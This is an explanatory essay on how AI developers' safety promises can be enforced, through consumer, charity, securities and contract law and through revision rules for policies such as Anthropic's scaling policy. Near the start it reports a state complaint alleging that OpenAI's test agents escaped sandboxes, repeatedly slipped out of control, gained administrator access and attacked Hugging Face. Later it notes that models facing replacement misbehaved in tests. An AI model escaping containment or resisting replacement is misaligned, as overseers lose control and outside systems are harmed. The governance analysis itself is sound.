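The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, and in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days,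 and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

The complaint also says that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that in one case agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The state also alleges that agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

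To win the first claim, the state generally has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statements, so the claim is much easier to prove than fraud. The statements also describe how OpenAI was already running its tests, so a court can check them against records from the time. OpenAI's late discovery of the attack is strong evidence against any claim of constant oversight, but OpenAI could argue that words such as "robust" are too vague to be false.

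The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers other people's computer systems more than its benefits to society can justify. Because this claim doesn't depend on a promise, it could be brought against a developer that had said nothing about safety, but it also does less to make companies keep their word.

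Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems, secure its test environments, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of four misleading statements, the two defendants would owe $20,000 together, but if it counted every Californian customer who saw them, they could owe billions.

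OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appears to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times.

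The point about other developers may help OpenAI show that its testing was reasonable by industry standards, but it does not rebut the claim of deception, because other developers with the same problem may have misled people too. OpenAI's cooperation is disputed, since the complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

The suit could also lead other developers to record or disclose less, because the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI and now appears near the front of the case against it. A court can reduce that risk by treating voluntary disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

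No court has ruled on either claim, and a final decision could take years. California, for example, sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million in 2022. That case shows that penalties of a few thousand dollars can add up, because the courts counted a very large number of misleading communications.

Other states are also using consumer law against OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman personally in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more attorneys general each sued in their own state courts on 14 October (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

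This route works best for standing promises and for claims about what a company is doing now. Promises about the future are harder to enforce this way, since a company that sincerely changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute might be an exception. If executives knew in July 2023 that the promise was unrealistic, as Mira Murati's reported remark suggests, the announcement itself may have been deceptive. But claims under California's Unfair Competition Law normally expire after four years. A claim about the announcement could therefore expire in July 2027, the same month OpenAI's four-year period for keeping the promise ends, unless a court decided that the time limit began later.

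### Charity and company law

OpenAI's original structure gave attorneys general another way to hold it to a promise. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which its founders thought was the best way to ensure that advanced AI benefited all of humanity, according to a letter it sent to Bonta in May 2025. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. If it does not, the attorney general can ask a court to intervene without showing that anyone lost money.

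OpenAI therefore needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, before it could restructure. OpenAI and the attorneys general agreed on several conditions in October 2025. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance. The California agreement is binding, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

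These agreements suit structural promises well because they list the powers the nonprofit must keep and let an official with subpoena power enforce them. They do less for safety in practice. For example, the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented it.

Outsiders who think an attorney general has been too lenient can do little except ask the office to reconsider. The San Francisco Foundation published a petition to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations called on Bonta to revisit the agreement, arguing that it did not adequately protect the charity's mission or money, according to EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026).

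Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding promises himself, alleging that the company had abandoned its mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit and not for profit. Bonta's office declined to join the case, according to TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*. The office did not see how the suit served the public and suspected that Musk wanted the charity's assets for his own purposes. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI. His lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid.

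The case went to trial in spring 2026, more than ten years after OpenAI's founding, and one of the issues was whether Musk had waited too long to sue. He failed to reverse the restructuring, which produced the foundation and the business that California sued in November. The trial still helped outsiders somewhat by making internal documents public, which the coalition relied on in its letter to Bonta. But a promise that depends on a former founder's emails and memories is a poor model for drafters. A written agreement would have made clear who could enforce the mission and for how long.

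Ordinary company law offers weaker enforcement. Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Courts also give directors wide discretion over the balance, so a shareholder probably could not win a case merely because a developer reserved 5% of its compute for safety instead of 10%.

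### Investors and contracts

Investors have stronger rights once a company sells shares to the public. In the United States, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an important false statement or was misleading because of what it left out. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. The company can be liable for the fall in the shares' value, except for any part it can show had other causes.

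Suppose a developer sold $20 billion of shares and wrote in its prospectus that it reserved 10% of its compute for safety research, when it actually reserved 5%. If the truth came out and the shares fell by 5.8%, as Kraft Heinz's did after news of its missed climate target, investors could claim up to $1.16 billion. But if the price barely moved, which Jiang and colleagues' results suggest is more likely, investors could claim little.

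The time limits are also too short for long-horizon promises, because these claims expire at most three years after the offering. If the shares went on sale in January 2027, investors could no longer bring such a claim when the example pledge ended in 2031. They could still sue over later false statements under a different rule, but would have to show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless. Securities law therefore suits statements about what a company is already doing, such as a quarterly report on reserved compute. A prospectus can also warn that management may change its safety policies at any time, which makes it harder for investors to show that a later change misled them.

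A contract avoids many of these problems. The developer in the example pledge could sign one with a university or nonprofit research institute, which would provide something in return, such as reviews of the safety research. The institute could sue for the missing chip-hours, or for the payments due under clause 9, and would only have to prove the terms and the shortfall. In California, it would normally have four years to sue over a breach of a written contract. Each quarter's shortfall would be a separate breach with its own deadline, so the institute could sue over the last quarter of 2031 until early 2036.

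American courts usually refuse to enforce a payment meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it. Clause 9 requires the developer to provide one and a half times the missing hours, which a court might accept as compensation for delay and disruption. A court would almost certainly reject a fixed charge of $2.5 billion for failing to provide $500 million of compute. The institute must also be independent of the developer, because otherwise it could agree to release the developer from its promise.

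Governments can use their own purchases in the same way, by making the pledge a condition of payment for AI services. A developer that knowingly made false statements to get paid would then risk a claim under the federal False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its loss. Employees can bring such cases on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money, which gives people who know about a breach a strong reason to report it. The act suits promises to commit resources, if the developer regularly signs statements that it is keeping them, but the false statement must have mattered to the government's decision to pay.

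### What a breach would cost

A fine of roughly $2.5 billion would be needed to deter a secret diversion of $500 million, according to the earlier calculation, which assumed a 30% chance of detection and a three-year delay. Most real penalties are far smaller. The table assumes that the developer falls short for four quarters, publishes four false statements and has put the pledge wherever each law requires.

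| Route | Further assumption | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each shortfall and each statement is a violation | $8 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same eight violations | $22 million |
| EU AI Act | The breach also violates the act, and turnover is $20 billion | $600 million |
| Unfair Competition Law | The court counts four statements by one defendant | $10,000 |
| Unfair Competition Law | The court counts 200,000 customers | $500 million |
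| Prospectus claim | $20 billion of shares fall by 5.8% | $1.16 billion |
| False Claims Act | The government lost $200 million | $600 million, plus a penalty for each claim |

Even the largest of these payments is less than half of what would be needed. If a breach would also destroy all future trust in the developer, a fine of about $1.2 billion would be enough, and a successful claim by investors would come close to that. Several claims could also succeed together. But the formula assumes that every detected breach leads to a fine. If plaintiffs won only half their cases, the necessary fine would double.

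Court orders can matter more than fines. A judge could require the developer to give its researchers the promised chips and to let a monitor check that it did. SB 53 provides only for fines, but it preserves the remedies in other laws. California's attorney general could probably argue that a breach of SB 53 is also an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and ask for an order. An order is most useful for promises with years left to run. It can't undo the release of a dangerous model, and a judge would be reluctant to design a safety programme if the promise gave no clear standard.

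### Promises made by governments

All these routes depend on laws and officials that may change before the promise falls due. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Anyone who had counted on those reports for the rest of the decade had no remedy, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders.

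The federal government then turned against state rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes it as actively opposing states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, although the paper also describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta opposed the ban, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Several bills that Congress discussed in 2026 would override some of these laws.

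Developers have encouraged the federal government's preference for voluntary rules. In late September 2026, while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign, company leaders met Trump to sign the White House accord and endorse a federal approach that favoured self-regulation (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

SB 53 is especially vulnerable to federal action. It does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. As an invented example, if there were a 15% chance each year that federal law would override it, SB 53 would have only a 44% chance of lasting the five years of the example pledge.

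A federal law that overrides state statutes can still leave contracts enforceable. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), customers sued an airline for devaluing their frequent-flyer miles. The US Supreme Court held that federal law barred their claims under Illinois' consumer fraud act but not their claims that the airline had broken its own contract. A federal law overriding state AI rules might also leave contracts alone, depending on its wording.

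Contracts can also bind governments. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and many of the banks collapsed or lost money. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the rules but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. A developer that gives officials an unreleased model should therefore get their promise of secrecy in a contract that states what the government will pay for a breach. The public needs similar protection when a developer's pledge relies on a statute. The drafter can provide it by naming a private party who may enforce the pledge and by stating that the pledge continues if the statute is repealed or overridden.

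## Changing a promise without emptying it

A court can hold a developer only to the version of a promise that is in force, so a promise that the developer can rewrite at will isn't binding. But banning all changes would also be a mistake, because anyone who writes a rule in 2026 for the models of 2031 will get parts of it wrong. For example, a test may measure the wrong skill, or a safeguard may stop working. The promise therefore needs a rule for changes that lets the developer correct mistakes but not get out of the promise when it becomes inconvenient.

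Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how difficult this is. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

### A promise withdrawn before its test

Anthropic expected to revise the policy from the beginning. In the first version, it compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it", because nobody had yet built the models that the higher safety levels were for. To avoid putting off the difficult parts forever, the company promised to define each level and its tests before reaching the level below.

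The second version, from October 2024, was more flexible. Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to show that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds, and it extended the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic also listed several ways it had fallen short of the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. Few companies volunteer such small breaches, and the list let readers compare the new rules with the problems that had prompted them.

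Anthropic made a less noticeable change on 31 March 2025, when it withdrew the promise to define the next level first in version 2.1 of its policy. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. By then the policy contained broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests promised in 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

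Anthropic's reason may well have been sound, but its public version history described the March changes as minor and did not mention the withdrawn promise. Readers could find the withdrawal only in a marked-up document linked from the same page. When Obsolete asked what a commitment was worth if the company could update it at any time, a spokesperson pointed to the company's process for changes, which requires the board's approval. The process does not limit what changes the board can approve.

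### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that safeguards cannot reduce enough | No training or release | A published explanation of why the benefits justify the risk |
| ASL-3 safeguards, already in place | Commitment | Commitment |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the whole industry |
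| AI that can do a junior researcher's job | A written case that the company has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic also kept its compliance officer and its anonymous channel for staff, and added the commitments that depend on competitors.

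Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons. It also described three problems that made each other worse: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had become less willing to regulate, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. In 2023 it had hoped that, by the time models were dangerous enough for those requirements to apply, the evidence would persuade governments to help. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

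Anthropic thought the old policy had worked well as a "forcing function" that pushed teams to finish safeguards before a launch, and it designed the roadmap to have the same effect. One goal was to get better than the outsiders in its reward programme at finding ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early, and preserves the original wording so readers can compare the result with the goal. This is some evidence that the roadmap works as intended, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

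### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause by releasing such a model would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. If Anthropic instead admitted a high risk in a report and defended the release, the reaction would be much weaker. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its roadmap goals.

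However, they point out that Anthropic weakened none of its existing safeguards. Its risk reports also cover some models that it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to proceed, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way. They prefer dropping the promise openly to keeping it and falling behind, or to keeping it and using the exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could also have announced that it wanted to drop the promise, then remained bound by it for some months while outsiders examined the reasons.

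Other critics are harsher. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that version 3.0 abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei answered by listing costly choices the company had made, such as delaying Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real. They are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety first, but they do not show whether it kept this promise.

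Part of the dispute is about how firm the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the old commitments to pause "implied". That understates what Anthropic had told people. In its 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called its "commitment to pause the scaling" perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Version 2.2 of the policy, the last before the rewrite, still opened by describing it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

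However, the policy had always included an exception and a procedure for changes, and by the company's own assessment no model had passed a threshold for which it lacked safeguards. It is most accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise before anything tested it. A court would probably not call that a breach, but the withdrawal still disappointed anyone who had joined the company, or argued against regulating it, because they believed the promise would hold.

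### Changes made close to a trigger

The timing of the changes is more troubling than their content. At least four came shortly before the changed provision would or might have mattered.

| Change | How close the test was |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025: Anthropic withdraws its promise to define ASL-4 first | It activated ASL-3 less than two months later |
| 14 May 2025: it excludes all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | It activated ASL-3 eight days later |
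| 24 February 2026: it removes the lower threshold for automated AI research | Two weeks earlier, it had written that ruling this threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| 8 July 2026: it narrows the remaining threshold for automated AI research | METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July |

Anthropic can reach the remaining threshold, in the last row, if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would at the normal rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In July the company ruled out counting the threshold as crossed if AI tools only prevent progress from slowing down, even if progress is twice as fast as it would have been without them.

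METR reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the situation as of 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

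On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its forecasts for future models. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic changed the threshold's definition to avoid ever meeting it. But Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and outsiders could not check the forecasts. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more monitoring, security research and reporting, but the company must delay its models only if the conditions about competitors also hold.

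Developers may well make most honest corrections when a trigger is near, because that is when they learn most about it, but a developer trying to get out of its promise would make changes then too. A good procedure should protect outsiders in either case.

### Promises undone by contracts and exceptions

A developer can also leave a promise unchanged and sign a contract that conflicts with it. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But Microsoft reportedly obtained the power to block mergers when it invested in OpenAI.

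OpenAI could still have stopped competing or lent the other project its researchers, but it could not have merged with that project if Microsoft objected. A merger might have been the most useful way to help. Microsoft could enforce its contract in court, while nobody could easily enforce the charter. The conflict was also hard to discover, because the contract was private and the charter stayed the same. A developer should therefore promise to disclose any agreement that limits its ability to keep a commitment, and to make later contracts subject to that commitment.

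Readers can at least see an exception that is written into the promise. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

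These conditions, particularly the duty to announce the change, are better than an unlimited right to rewrite the policy, but OpenAI makes every judgement itself. The least careful competitor also sets the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could in principle lower its own to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, provided it judged that the overall risk had hardly changed. A drafter could limit this by stating how far the safeguards may fall and ending the exception after, say, three months unless an outside body renews it.

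### Promises meant to outlast the company

Some promises have to outlast the people who made them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons: some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, models facing replacement have misbehaved in tests, and models might have interests that matter morally.

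Storing a model costs little compared with training it. If two secure copies cost $5,000 a year to keep, a fund of $125,000 earning 4% could pay for them indefinitely. The harder problem is that the guaranteed period ends when the company does, which is when the weights are most at risk.

Whether the promise survives depends on how control changes. If a buyer acquires Anthropic's shares, the company and its promise survive, but a new board could withdraw the promise. If a buyer acquires only the models and computers, it usually takes on only the obligations it agrees to. Anthropic could then close, having kept its promise to preserve the weights for as long as the company exists, and the buyer could delete them. In a bankruptcy, the person managing the company's affairs has to raise money for its creditors. They could sell the weights of recent models and stop paying to store old ones that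 nobody wants. Even a contract to preserve the weights might not prevent this, because a bankrupt company can often abandon a contract and leave the other side with a claim for damages that the company cannot fully pay.

Anthropic could make the promise much stronger by giving an independent archive encrypted copies, and the money to store them, years before any financial trouble. The archive would own its copies, so creditors would normally have no claim on them. But every extra copy is another target for thieves, so the decryption key should be split among five institutions, with at least three needed to use it.

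### What a trust or a nonprofit parent can secure

Some developers protect promises that require judgement by giving lasting powers to a body that does not profit from breaking those promises. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company decided being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because that legal form does not make directors accountable to the public. The company therefore created the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it a special class of shares.

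Those shares let the Trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and so indirectly influence every later version of the scaling policy. It has been slow to use this power. Time magazine reported in 2024 that the Trust would choose three of five directors by that November, but the following May Obsolete found only four directors in total on the company's website. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four seats was still vacant in October 2026. While a seat is empty, the board can split evenly, and the chief executive then has the deciding vote.

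The Trust's powers also have limits, which matter most in a serious conflict. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders received 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though not on the Trust's directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the Trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model for more tests. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

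Each founder's shares were worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and employees held an estimated $232 billion between them. Even with that much at stake, requiring all seven founders to agree is a real safeguard, because any one of them can save the Trust. But that protection depends on who the founders are, and they will eventually leave. The filing also provides for their departure. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that even if the Trust's shares passed to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission, directors would have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But a new owner could probably interpret "the long-term benefit of humanity" to suit itself.

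Nobody has yet seen the Trust resist the founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the Trust and the founders were aligned when Anthropic held back Mythos, and that the company felt it was ahead at the time.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has firmer legal support than the Trust in one respect: the company could hardly remove the nonprofit's powers without the state attorneys general noticing. Yet OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in 2025 with the nonprofit in place, and was rewriting it again in 2026. Both arrangements protect the power to choose directors better than they protect any particular promise. A drafter who wants the Trust or the nonprofit to protect a specific promise should give it a veto over changes to the promise's wording.

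Until then, the written policy is a safer guide than what executives say. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise is much stronger than the scaling policy, which commits the company to delay only in certain situations. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Adding Amodei's promise to the policy would be the easiest way to resolve the contradiction.

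### A revision procedure

A drafter can allow corrections and still protect the people who rely on a promise by adding rules like these:

1. The Developer will publish every proposed change with all additions and deletions marked, and will keep all earlier versions online.
2. A change that weakens the promise takes effect no sooner than six months after publication. A change weakens the promise if it permits anything that the old text forbade, or drops anything that the old text required.
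3. The Developer will state what it has learned since it made the promise, and publish the evidence.
4. A weakening needs the consent of a named outside body, which will publish its reasons.
5. A change that only strengthens the promise needs the board's approval and can take effect immediately.
6. The Developer may not propose a weakening once a model is within six months' expected progress of a trigger. The outside body may excuse a single model if the trigger is clearly wrong.
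7. The Developer will not sell its business or its models unless the buyer accepts the promise in writing, and will sign no contract that conflicts with it.

The definition in rule 2 prevents a developer from hiding a weakening among improvements. If a new version adds a report and removes a safeguard, the developer can start reporting at once but has to wait to remove the safeguard. Some changes will look trivial. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. This weakens the promise, although the need for secrecy may justify it, and an outside body could approve it quickly.

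Rule 6 stops a developer from waiting until its models are close to the trigger before proposing to weaken a promise, which the six-month delay alone would not prevent. Suppose the trigger is 84 points on a test and models gain 2 points a month. Without rule 6, a developer whose best model scored 82 could announce a change, reach the trigger a month later, pause for five months and then continue without the safeguards. The rule requires it to propose any weakening before its models pass 72 points, six months before they would reach the trigger, when it knows less about which version would suit it.

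A resource promise has no trigger, so notice and approval requirements have to provide most of the protection. Suppose the developer in the example pledge delivers the first year in full, and at the start of each later year there is a 20% chance that it wants to stop. If it can stop immediately, it will deliver an average of $3.4 billion of the promised $5 billion. Requiring a year's notice raises the average to $4.0 billion. Requiring approval from an outside body that refuses half of all requests to stop would raise it to $4.1 billion without notice and $4.4 billion with a year's notice.

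The research institute that signs the contract is the obvious candidate for the outside body, since a contract normally cannot change without both sides' consent. But the institute might be too strict and block a sensible correction, and the developer would then waste chips on research that no longer helped anyone. A developer that fears this may promise less. Drafters should therefore apply the strict rules only to the few provisions that outsiders rely on most, and let the developer change test methods and reporting formats as it learns.

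### The February 2026 change under this procedure

Anthropic would have met some of these rules. It published a long explanation, admitted that it was making a major change, and kept the old versions online. Its new reports and roadmap were mostly improvements, so they could have started immediately under rule 5.

Version 3.0 would have failed the rules on notice. It took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, and in May 2026 the company's list of versions still had no marked-up copy of it, though it had one for each later version. Anthropic requires itself only to publish a new version by the date it takes effect.

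The laboratory trial and RAND's finding about security supported the claims that the thresholds were ambiguous and that one company could not meet some requirements alone, but the claim that a pause by one company alone would make the world less safe was a prediction. The board had to consult the Trust but did not need its approval.

The change would also have broken rule 6. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold for automated AI research, but had admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A developer that close to a threshold should not be able to remove it. Under the procedure, the threshold would have stayed in place, and Anthropic would have had to write its case about the risks once a model crossed it, unless the outside body excused that model. Anthropic could probably have done this,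 since it was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

The pause promise is harder to judge because the higher safety levels were further away. Anthropic could have proposed withdrawing it in February, and the change could have taken effect on 24 August if the outside body agreed. That body might well have accepted that no company could meet the highest security standard alone, but asked Anthropic to keep a narrower promise, such as a pause of fixed length while governments and competitors examined the evidence. Even if it had approved the withdrawal unchanged, legislators would have had six months' warning.
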